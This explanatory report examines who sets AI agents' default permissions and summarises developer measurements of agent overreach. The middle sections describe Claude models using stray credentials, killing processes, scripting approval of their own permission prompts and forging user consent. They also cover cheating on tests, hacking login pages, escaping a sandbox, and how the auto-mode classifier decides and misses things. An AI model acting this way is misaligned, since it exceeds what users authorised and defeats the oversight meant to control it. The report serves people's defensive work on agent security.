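# Who sets the default permissions of AI agents: model developers, tool platforms or deploying organisations

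## What is a permission default, and who can set one?

A permission default is the access or approval rule that applies to an AI agent when nobody has chosen another. An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, taking actions such as opening a file or running a command and using each result to choose the next step. Organisations use agents in code repositories, cloud accounts and mailboxes. What an agent can do there depends on its credentials, its tools and the rules about when it must ask for approval. Different companies control these settings, and some settings remain in place only because nobody has reviewed them.

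### Agents, harnesses and the three parties

The model inside an agent only produces text, some of which is structured requests to use a tool with certain arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, reads each request, runs the tool, adds the result to the running list of messages and passes the list back to the model. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loop with the job of putting next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The harness gives the model the user's location and descriptions of a weather tool and a spreadsheet tool. The model requests the forecast, the harness fetches it, the model requests a file write, and the loop continues until the model signals that the job is finished. The paper compares the harness to the kernel of an operating system, the core program that stands between other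 programs and the machine's files and devices. It compares the model to a user, whose requests the system has to check.

A permission exists only where something other than the model can block the model's requests, so an instruction in a prompt is not a permission. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep security guidance in text files that the harness feeds to the model. Only the model applies that guidance, so text that arrives later can override it. A line such as "stay out of the production database" may change what the model requests, but it can't block a request the model has already made.

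Three kinds of party can arrange for a refusal. A model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the model and tests its behaviour. Some developers also sell agent products, whose harnesses come with approval rules already set. A tool platform is a service or protocol through which an agent acts, such as a code host like GitHub, a cloud service or a server that offers tools. The platform decides what kinds of credential exist and how finely they divide access. A deploying organisation puts an agent to work and grants it credentials. The term also covers a lone programmer running an agent on a laptop.

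Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, assign most of the work to the deploying organisation, which selects the models and tools, sets policies, provisions credentials and takes operational responsibility. Their review divides authority into five layers (human user, deployer, main agent, sub-agents, tool endpoints), none of which is the company that trained the model. This reasonably describes whose authority is involved in a tool call, but it would mislead as an account of who chose the defaults, because a developer that ships a harness has decided which actions run without asking for approval before any deployer installs it.

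One company can hold two or three of these roles. OpenAI trains models and sells Codex, a coding agent, and it is also a deploying organisation when its own staff use Codex. GitHub runs a code host and offers its own coding agent, Copilot. The three roles do not cover the makers of harnesses such as the code editor Cursor and the open-source agent OpenClaw, who need not have trained the model inside. They set the same defaults as a model developer that ships a harness, so for questions about defaults they belong with model developers.

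### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

Security engineers had a standard for default permissions long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed eight design principles, including least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Fail-safe defaults means that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that access is denied where no rule exists. Saltzer had already argued for this in *Protection in Multics*, a memo on an early time-sharing system, where he wrote that "the default situation is lack of access" and that designers must justify why an object should be accessible rather than why it should not. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*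 illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which does not let outsiders in.

An agent can have fail-safe defaults and still violate least privilege, because fail-safe defaults cover only the access a program has when nobody has made a decision about it, while least privilege covers all the access it holds. For example, an agent may start with no access, but if its user approves everything in the first five minutes, it ends up with far more access than it needs.

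Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that least privilege is also harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to an ordinary program. A payroll program needs the same tables every month, but an agent may summarise a bug report in the morning, repair a build in the afternoon, and discover halfway through a task that it needs something else. Fixed permissions broad enough for all its tasks will be too broad for nearly every one of them, while narrow permissions lead to frequent requests for more access. Parkinson and colleagues propose lending authority for short periods. The agent keeps a small set of baseline permissions and leases any others, at a price that rises with the power of the permissions it holds. In their illustrative settings, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. They tested the idea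 in a short simulation of one example, but not with real agents. Until ordinary products offer something similar, whoever sets the default has to choose a compromise before knowing the task.

### Four controls and their intersection

Credential scope is the set of operations and resources that a token, key or account permits. The service that receives the credential enforces this scope, whatever the agent's harness does. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that a scope limits access and does not add to the permissions a user already has. A token with an administrator's scope therefore gives no administrative power if its owner is not an administrator.

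The tools exposed are the operations that the harness offers to the model. Many of them now come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents discover and use tools. Whoever configures the server can offer ten tools or a hundred without changing the credential they use.

A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It is of little use unless it operates outside the agent it confines. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so it lacked this separation.

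The approval policy determines which actions need consent from a person or an automated check before they run. The idea is older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

A simple model joins the four. Let a permission be an operation paired with a resource, such as "write" on one repository, and let each control be the set of permissions that it lets through: *C* for credentials, *T* for tools, *S* for the sandbox and *A* for approval. An action succeeds only if all four sets contain it. The agent's effective authority *E*, meaning everything it can actually bring about, is then the intersection:

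$$E = C \cap T \cap S \cap A$$

One tight control is enough to stop an action, even if the others are loose. In GitHub's MCP server, for example, the tools an agent sees can vary separately from its credentials. If the user supplies an older "classic" token, the server looks up the token's scopes and hides the tools they do not cover (GitHub, 2026). With a newer "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool and relies on GitHub's interface for programs (its API) to refuse calls the token does not permit. An agent with a narrow fine-grained token can therefore see a tool for merging code and call it, but the call returns an error and nothing is merged, because *C* is narrow even though *T* is wide.

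Some of these terms restrict an agent less than the notation suggests. A command shell is a single tool that can do almost anything its credentials allow, so once an agent has one, *T* hardly restricts it. The effect of *A* depends on how people answer permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of its coding agent's prompts. Most of those requests may well have been fine, so the figure is not proof that users were careless, but an approval rule removes little from the intersection if people nearly always say yes.

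The model's main exception lies in *C*. It is tempting to read *C* as the credential somebody gave to the agent. It has to cover every credential the agent can reach:

$$C = C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots \cup C_n$$

Here *C*₁ may be the token that the user issued on purpose, while the rest are credentials that happen to be within the agent's reach: a cloud key in a configuration file, a login that another program saved, a token that a tool server kept from an earlier session. Security engineers call these ambient credentials. The other three controls reduce the agent's authority, but each stray credential increases it without anyone deciding that it should. Parkinson and colleagues regard the most demanding assumption in their design as the requirement that every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues credentials. The design's guarantees depend on this because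 that component can count only the authority it has issued.

Ordinary setup instructions can produce the problem. GitHub (2026) advises users of its MCP server, in the README, to store their token in an environment variable or a local .env file, which is sound advice for keeping tokens out of shared code. Suppose the user also starts the server in read-only mode, so that it offers no write tools. If the same agent has a shell, and neither the harness nor the sandbox hides the variable or file, the agent can read the token and call GitHub directly. The read-only setting restricted *T* for one server but did not change *C*, which the agent can still use through the shell.

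Surapani and colleagues discuss a related failure by its traditional name, the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its legitimate power for someone who has no right to the result. This can happen without a stray credential, for instance when an agent obeys an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page.

The intersection also treats permissions one at a time, but some dangers come only from combinations. Reading strangers' comments, reading private files and posting in public are each fairly harmless on their own. An agent that does all three in one session can follow an instruction in a comment and publish the files. Parkinson and colleagues therefore add a rule, adapted from a proposal by Meta, that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes state. In their scheme, the session keeps a record of what the agent has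 read, so an agent that gives up access to the private files still cannot post in public.

### Defaults, ceilings and grants

A default is the value that holds until someone changes it. A ceiling is a limit that a party further down cannot exceed. A grant is a deliberate decision to give access. (Parkinson and colleagues use "grant" for any policy decision that confers a permission; the narrower sense is more useful when the question is who chose.)

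The lifetime of a GitHub token can involve a default, a grant and a ceiling. GitHub lets people share links that fill in the form for a fine-grained token. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, if the link leaves out the expiry date, the token lasts 30 days by default, or less where a stricter policy applies. A user who enters 90 days instead makes a grant. The ceiling is the organisation's maximum, which for fine-grained tokens is 366 days unless the organisation sets another figure. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* adds that an organisation cannot exceed the maximum of the enterprise that owns it. The ceiling therefore has its own default, since GitHub's choice of 366 days applies to everyone in the organisation even if the administrator has never opened the settings page.

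Agent products have similar ceilings, called managed settings, which an administrator imposes on all users in an organisation. Ceilings matter because any user with access to a setting can undo a cautious default in a few seconds, whereas only the party that set a ceiling, or a party with higher authority, can raise it.

Defaults matter largely because people are unlikely to review them, at least when they are too generous. Saltzer observed in the Multics memo that unwanted access paths go unnoticed in routine use, because routine use does not try them. Somebody fixes a default that is too narrow because it produces an error on the first day, but one that is too wide produces no error to prompt a change. Complaints therefore push settings only toward wider access.

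The figures that Parkinson and colleagues collect fit this account. One study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts that run inside repositories, found that 99.8% had more permissions than they needed. In one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, people and programs used 1% of the permissions they held. These figures show that unused access tends to stay in place, but they don't isolate the effect of defaults, since someone may have chosen a broad setting on purpose to save trouble later.

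A platform can also change a default for users who have never chosen a setting. Version 0.5.0 of GitHub's MCP server enabled every group of tools by default. In October 2025 GitHub (2025) cut the default to five groups, and users who had never specified a list got the shorter one when they upgraded. GitHub's stated reasons were better tool selection, better performance and more efficient use of resources. They did not include security, although the change narrowed what agents could do through the server.

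### One token, part by part

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a programmer connects a coding agent to GitHub through the MCP server and authenticates with a classic personal access token, a string that stands in for a password. The token has one scope, "repo". The programmer asks the agent to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one repository. The agent needs two reading tools on that repository to do this.

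In the version described by the server's June 2026 README, it gets 39 tools, 16 of which can write. The five default groups contain 41 tools, but the server hides two that look up teams because they need a scope that this token lacks. Of the 16 that can write, three act on issues, seven on pull requests (proposed changes to code) and six on repositories. They include tools to merge a pull request, push files, delete a file and create a repository.

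All this applies in every repository the programmer can reach. A classic token covers all of the programmer's personal repositories and all those that the programmer can access in any organisation. Parkinson and colleagues imagine a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Sixteen writing tools across 50 repositories make some 800 ways to change something, for a task that calls for none. (The product is rough, since the tool that creates a repository does not act on an existing one.)

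Several parties had a hand in this:

| Part of the access | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| The "repo" scope joins reading and writing | GitHub, as tool platform; its list has no read-only scope for private code |
| A classic token with that scope | The programmer, for the deploying organisation: a grant |
| Every repository within reach | GitHub designed classic tokens to work this way; the deploying organisation decided what the programmer can reach |
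| The organisation accepts classic tokens | GitHub, by default; an organisation or enterprise owner can refuse them |
| Five groups of tools, writing tools included | GitHub, by default; whoever configures the server can shorten the list or make it read-only |
| Approval before a write, and the sandbox | The maker of the harness, by default; the deploying organisation can usually change both |

The model developer appears only in the last row, and only if it also made the harness. The other five rows reflect nothing it learned about the model in testing.

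The programmer is partly to blame, because a fine-grained token that could only read issues in the one repository would have been enough for this task. GitHub introduced these tokens in 2022, with more than 50 permissions that the user can each set to no access, read, or read and write (GitHub, 2022). GitHub's documentation recommends fine-grained tokens, but its other choices encourage the use of broader, classic tokens. The MCP server's README lists "repo" first under its advice to grant minimum scopes. According to GitHub's *Enforcing policies for personal access tokens in your enterprise*, organisations and enterprises accept both kinds of token by default. An organisation can require an administrator to approve each fine-grained token, but GitHub offers no such step for classic tokens, so they need no approval unless the organisation blocks them altogether. Some programmers also cannot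 use a fine-grained token, because it does not let them contribute to a public repository whose owner has not made them a member. This rules it out for much volunteer work on open-source software.

A token with only the "repo" scope cannot delete a repository, because GitHub requires a separate scope for that. But "repo" does allow changes that none of the default tools can make. These include changes to a repository's collaborators and to its webhooks, which send data to outside addresses when something happens in the repository. An agent that has a shell and finds the token in its environment could make those changes too.

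### Capability and propensity

Permissions determine what an agent can do. To assess how likely it is to use access that the task does not need, people who test models distinguish capability from propensity. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as finding a stray credential and working out which service accepts it. A propensity is how often the model tends to do such a thing under given conditions when nobody has asked for it. A weaker model may use stray credentials more often than a highly capable one. Propensity is measured as a rate. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which researchers gave 11 agents a choice between tools across 544 scenarios, and six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Those agents stayed within the access they had, so the test did not measure overreach, which is an action beyond what the user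 authorised, taken by the agent in pursuit of the task. Model developers also measure overreach, and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Any such rate applies only to the harness, tools and instructions used in the test. The programmer with the classic token would need to know the rate for an agent with a shell, 16 writing tools and 50 repositories, a combination that no model developer chose.

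## What do model developers measure about agents that exceed their authority?

Model developers measure how often a model exceeds its authority, either by observing it during real work or by giving it a task that would be easier to finish that way. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic published a good deal of this evidence in the system cards for its Claude models.

### Monitoring the developer's own use

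Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic let its employees use early versions and asked them to report surprising behaviour. In one case described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), somebody asked the model to open a pull request on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model was aware that the token belonged to a different user. In another case, the model needed to search an internal knowledge base but had no tool for this. It found a token for Slack, a workplace chat service, on the computer and used it to message a question-answering bot in a public channel from the user's account.

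Both tokens were ambient credentials, but other incidents involved no credentials. In one, the model treated a process it had launched as broken and shut down every process belonging to the same user. In another, it used an internal tool in an unsupported way, which required setting a variable whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED".

Employees report only what they notice, so Anthropic also used a monitor built on an older Claude model to check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, its coding agent. The monitor found more incidents of the same kind, including cases where the model set overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic described these incidents as occasional but gave no rate.

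In April, Anthropic gave rates for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released to a limited group. It said automated monitoring of internal use had found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is usually one response from the model, so a long session contains many. In another group of cases, also below 0.01%, the model started sub-agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended. Claude Code once stopped an early version from launching a second agent with its permission checks turned off. The model then launched the agent with the checks on and wrote a script that simulated a keypress to approve the command when the permission prompt appeared.

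The circumstances of these attempts may be more useful to an administrator than the rates. Anthropic found that the attempts were most common when the agent lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. An agent whose sandbox was too restrictive for its job sometimes tried to start the job with looser permissions, and an agent without Slack or GitHub credentials sometimes searched for them. Narrow permissions can therefore lead to the behaviour they are meant to contain. This is a poor reason to widen them, but an administrator who narrows an agent's credentials should also remove stray credentials from its environment and give it a way to request more access.

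Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the same ceiling of 0.01%. (These are one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable is the version for general use.) In some of the incidents the agent forged the user's consent, which shows that an approval rule is weak if the agent can write the approval itself. One check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the agent passed it by making up a quotation from the user. In another incident, a sub-agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user, who had written only "post". The main agent then started a new sub-agent with a message, written as if from the user, confirming that the user had written the review. Auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier screens actions before they run, blocked this command.

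### Tests that block the authorised route

Monitoring captures only the situations that employees happen to create, while a staged test lets the developer create a situation and repeat it any number of times.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on simulated computers that the model operated through the screen. It altered them so that the model could not finish the task as intended, and added an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as a hidden programming interface or credentials for getting past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but was more prone than earlier models to milder workarounds. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a repository that didn't exist, it created both the repository and the issue.

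Anthropic also tried system prompts (standing instructions to the model) that discouraged such behaviour. Opus 4.6 still overreached, though Anthropic said previous models had not. Instructions had more effect in a test with impossible coding problems, where the model could give up or cheat, for example by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the known tests. Opus 4.6 cheated on 50% of the problems by default and on 23% when the prompt asked it to report unreasonable tasks instead. This result gives some idea of how much an organisation can expect from a written rule, although cheating on a coding test is different from exceeding one's access.

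Anthropic designed two further tests of destructive actions for Mythos Preview. In the first, the model takes over a half-finished task in a simulated production system that other people depend on. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and no human is available to guide the model. Another model invents the output of every tool, so nothing real can break. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases, and the grader judged it ineffective in a further 0.5% because it gave up before looking properly for a safe solution. An unofficial wiki page about the card, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, gives total failure rates of 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Those totals include cases where the model gave up too early, so they overstate how often the older models took destructive actions.

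For the second test, Anthropic collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive action, asked each tested model for one next action, and had another model judge whether that action was destructive. The wiki page *Reckless Agentic Behavior* puts the rates in Anthropic's chart at 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The card's text supports the lower rate for Mythos Preview and confirms that all the rates were below 50%, but it does not give these ranges. The chart separates clearly destructive actions from borderline ones, and the wiki page does not explain which it counted.

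The gap between the models depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the transcripts, so a ratio of about two to one is not a general measure of the improvement. Because the repeat rate is low, a small pilot can miss the problem. If a model takes a destructive action 20% of the time in a given situation, an organisation that tests the situation four times has about a 40% chance of seeing no destructive action.

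### Automated audits

Each staged test covers one kind of situation. To cover more, Anthropic has an investigator model probe the model under test by playing the user and simulating the environment, including the tools and their results. A separate judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The September audit used about 2,100 scenario descriptions and 4,100 sessions per model. Some sessions ran on real but isolated computers, and some continued from actual internal sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly.

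Several of the scores measure overreach, such as ignoring explicit constraints, bypassing approval, or using tools in consequential ways that go beyond what the user asked for. The results are averages on a scale that goes up to 10, and Anthropic advises using them mainly to compare models. Averaging also obscures severity, so a model that very occasionally wipes a database could score much the same as one that often edits a few more lines than it should.

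Anthropic's audit missed the worst behaviour of early Mythos Preview versions because the investigator model had trouble simulating very long sessions on networked computers. The audit was part of a new 24-hour testing period before staff could use the model in Claude Code. It was larger than before, and security specialists also tried to provoke misconduct. Anthropic found no reason to hold the model back, and the most concerning incidents appeared only later, in monitored use.

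A model may also recognise the audit as a test and behave better than it would in real use. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that the card for a later model underestimates this awareness. It also objects that most of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic checked for favouritism by running the Mythos Preview audit with two different investigators and found none, but both were Claude models. The post argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

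### Why the rates differ so widely

The highest rate in the September card comes from a task that opened on a login page but supplied no credentials. Every production Claude model tried to guess a login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training, where a small fraction of exercises had the same flaw and rewarded guesses such as "admin" and "admin123". It then reviewed all its computer-use exercises, found that around half rewarded hacking or left room for it, and withdrew them from future training runs until it could improve them.

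The published rates for related behaviour span at least four orders of magnitude:

| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing credentials at a login page | All production Claude models | 100% | Test run |
| More serious hacks at a login page | Mythos 5.1 | About 20% | Test run |
| Misusing or searching for credentials, attempts included | Mythos 5.1 | 0.43% | Training episode |
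| Destructive action in simulated production | Mythos Preview | 0.3% | Test case |
| Escalating access when blocked | Mythos Preview | About 0.2% | Training episode |
| Getting round restrictions in internal use | Mythos Preview, Fable 5.1 | Below 0.01% | Monitored completion |

Most of the difference comes from the denominator. Let *o* be the share of completions in which the model has an opportunity to overreach, *p* the chance that it takes the opportunity, and *d* the chance that the monitor notices. If false alarms are ignored, the monitored rate *m* is:

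$$m = o \times p \times d$$

A staged test puts the obstacle in every run, so the obstacle rate *o* is 1. The grader looks for one particular behaviour, so the detection rate *d* should be high. The result estimates *p*, the rate at which the model exceeds its authority when it meets the obstacle, under the conditions of the test. In ordinary work *o* is small. Suppose that one completion in 20,000 involves a login page for which the agent has no credentials, that the model always guesses the credentials and that the monitor always notices. The monitored rate is then 0.005%, even though *p* is 100%.

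The deploying organisation has considerable control over *o*, since an agent with the right credentials and a suitable sandbox will seldom meet an obstacle. Anthropic's ceiling of 0.01% reflects its own tools, staff and mix of tasks. An organisation that gives agents too little access and leaves stray tokens within their reach should expect a higher rate from the same model. A rate measured in a staged test applies better to other organisations, provided the test resembles their situation. But *p* varies too, and a model under time pressure with no human to ask may overreach more than one whose user is present.

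A rate per completion can also make the risk look smaller than it is. At a rate of 0.01%, an organisation that runs 500 sessions a day, with 200 completions in each, would see 10 attempts a day. Anthropic's actual rate may be well below its ceiling, and some of the attempts it counted failed. The success rate depends partly on the sandbox. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, so roughly four in five attempts failed.

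### A mixed trend

Newer Claude models overreach less on some measures. On an updated version of the screen-based test, Mythos Preview took fewer unapproved actions than Opus 4.6 and responded better to prompts that discouraged them. Although it was the best behaved model Anthropic had released, Anthropic judged that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and people give it more access and check it less. Early versions of Mythos Preview had extracted credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API from the memory of running programs, which is much harder to search than a configuration file. An organisation that grants wider permissions because a model overreaches less often may end up with more risk than before.

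In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than in Opus 4.7. The June models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, did not continue the improvement. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly level with Opus 4.8's and slightly worse than Mythos Preview's, and acknowledged that Mythos 5 still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties.

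In the September audit, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less than previously released models. It tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 did, and significantly less often than Mythos 5. But it was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and more likely to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. An organisation that moved from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 would therefore have a little more reason to put approval outside the agent's control, even though ignored instructions would be a little less of a concern.

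The overall risk ratings do not show these differences. In a corrected copy of the June card, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit.

### What the figures leave out

An administrator deciding whether an agent should keep shell access or a write token would want to know how often the model misuses each. Anthropic's monitoring figures are hard to use for this because their denominators are incomplete. Anthropic gives the 0.01% ceiling without saying how many completions it monitored or in how many the agent faced an obstacle. The monitored traffic for Fable 5.1 also mixes ordinary work with test transcripts. The Mythos Preview card mentions "a few dozen significant incidents" without giving a total,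 and it counts different behaviours in different units (completions, interactions, transcripts and training episodes).

The rates also combine all tools and credentials. The incident descriptions mention GitHub tokens, Slack tokens and permission settings, but an administrator cannot tell from them whether misplaced GitHub tokens are a more common problem than sub-agents with too many permissions. The most useful figure would be how often the model uses a stray credential when its own is insufficient and the stray one is within reach. Anthropic's staged tests create nearly this situation, and Anthropic suggests that workarounds are most common under these conditions, but it gives no rate for each type of credential.

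Results from one harness may not hold in another. Anthropic says that its September assessment focused on the model, in a variety of harnesses, rather than on specific products. Its monitoring covered its own staff, and auto mode blocked several of the attempts that staff encountered. The same attempts might have succeeded in another company's harness without a similar check. One of Anthropic's testing partners found a problem that the internal tests had missed, and it came to light only because the partner had built a different environment. The partner put Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files that should have been out of reach. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity because the model altered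 nothing outside the test and did not hide what it had done.

Comparisons between developers are even harder. Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source audit tool that works with any company's models, and used it to compare Mythos Preview with competitors in 362 simulated investigations. The comparison covered broad misbehaviour, deception and flattery, among other things, but had no separate score for overreach. Other companies cannot simply rerun Anthropic's internal audit on their own models, because Anthropic limits what it publishes about the scenarios. Future models might otherwise learn about them in training and recognise the test.

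## Which permissions do model developers set by default?

Anthropic and OpenAI set default approval rules for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions. Codex confines the agent to a sandbox and asks for the user's approval before the agent acts outside it.

### From approval prompts to auto mode

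Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes as purposefully conservative. Its drawback is approval fatigue, in which people who see dozens of similar prompts a day stop paying attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argued for a new default.

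Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and Anthropic takes the contrast with the 97% as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, but a plan contains many decisions, so users have more to object to, and most single commands are harmless.

The settings that users chose are stronger evidence. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program to run, and such programs can do almost anything. About 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, so the original default had no effect on them.

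Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a replacement for both the prompts and the bypass. It was first a preview for Team plans, and an administrator had to approve it before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). In June Anthropic (2026) extended it to three cloud platforms that resell Claude (Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry) for customers who set a variable to opt in. It became generally available on 10 July, although users still had to choose the mode. A day later, Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026) reported that the cloud platforms no longer required the variable.

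That changed on 14 August, when auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic left it optional for Enterprise plans, API accounts and the cloud platforms to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to switch them in the following month. On 22 October it was still saying it would email Enterprise administrators before the switch.

By late November, Claude Code's built-in default had switched to auto mode. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the starting mode on every plan and provider from version 2.1.283 onwards, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, the new name for the original prompts. Runs with no person present also start in Manual mode, and Claude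 Code then refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

In eight months, auto mode went from opt-in to opt-out for administrators. Those who do not want it can choose another starting mode or turn auto mode off in managed settings.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Each action goes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies to it decides the outcome.

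The sequence starts with the rules that users and administrators have written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those that permit any shell command or any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip every later check. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a project's test command, stay in force. The suspended rules return when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete.

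Next, a built-in allowlist lets Claude Code read files and search code, because these actions change nothing. It also allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can review and reverse them through version control. Some protected files are exceptions, and Claude Code asks the user before its first read outside the project.

Everything else goes to the classifier, a separate model that replaces the human approver. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and sub-agent launches. If the programmer with the classic GitHub token used auto mode, calls to the 16 writing tools would go to the classifier unless a rule already covered them.

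The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and it receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which is slower and uses more compute, seldom runs.

Anthropic gives the classifier mainly the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations, so a claim that an action is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier" can't influence the classifier's decision. It also withholds the results of tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Without this information, the classifier cannot always determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine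 whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and results, the classifier performed worse on overreach. With the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In auto mode, no narrow rule would cover that command, and it is neither a read nor an edit to a project file, so it would go to the classifier. The classifier should block it because deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

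When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer alternative. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. Users cannot change these thresholds. In March, a run with no user to ask stopped at this point. According to Anthropic's November documentation, the agent in such a run keeps working, but the blocked action still does not run.

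Sub-agents need extra checks because a sub-agent receives another agent's instructions as a user's message, so anything it does would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, then each of its actions, and finally its report. A bad report only gets a warning attached to it.

In auto mode, the classifier also takes into account instructions the user gives in conversation, which otherwise only the agent's own model applies. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block a push. But Claude Code does not store the instruction as a rule, and it can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

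The classifier's policy is itself a default, and Anthropic has both loosened and tightened it. In March, the block rules covered pushing code directly to a repository's main branch. By November, the documentation listed pushes to any branch of the current repository, including the default one, as allowed, although the classifier still checks their content and the code host's own protections still apply. Newer versions had also begun to block an agent from requesting the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on. Customers who had configured nothing received both changes with their updates.

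Auto mode also allows an agent to read a .env file and send the credentials in it to the service they belong to. GitHub suggests keeping the token for its MCP server in a .env file, so auto mode may let an agent use that token through the shell. Only a rule about the particular action, such as the one against merging a pull request that no human has approved, would then stop the agent.

### The March results

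Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Overreach let through | Synthetic leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut unnecessary blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also allowed some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic chose this balance for all its customers, though a hospital or a bank might have preferred more interruptions.

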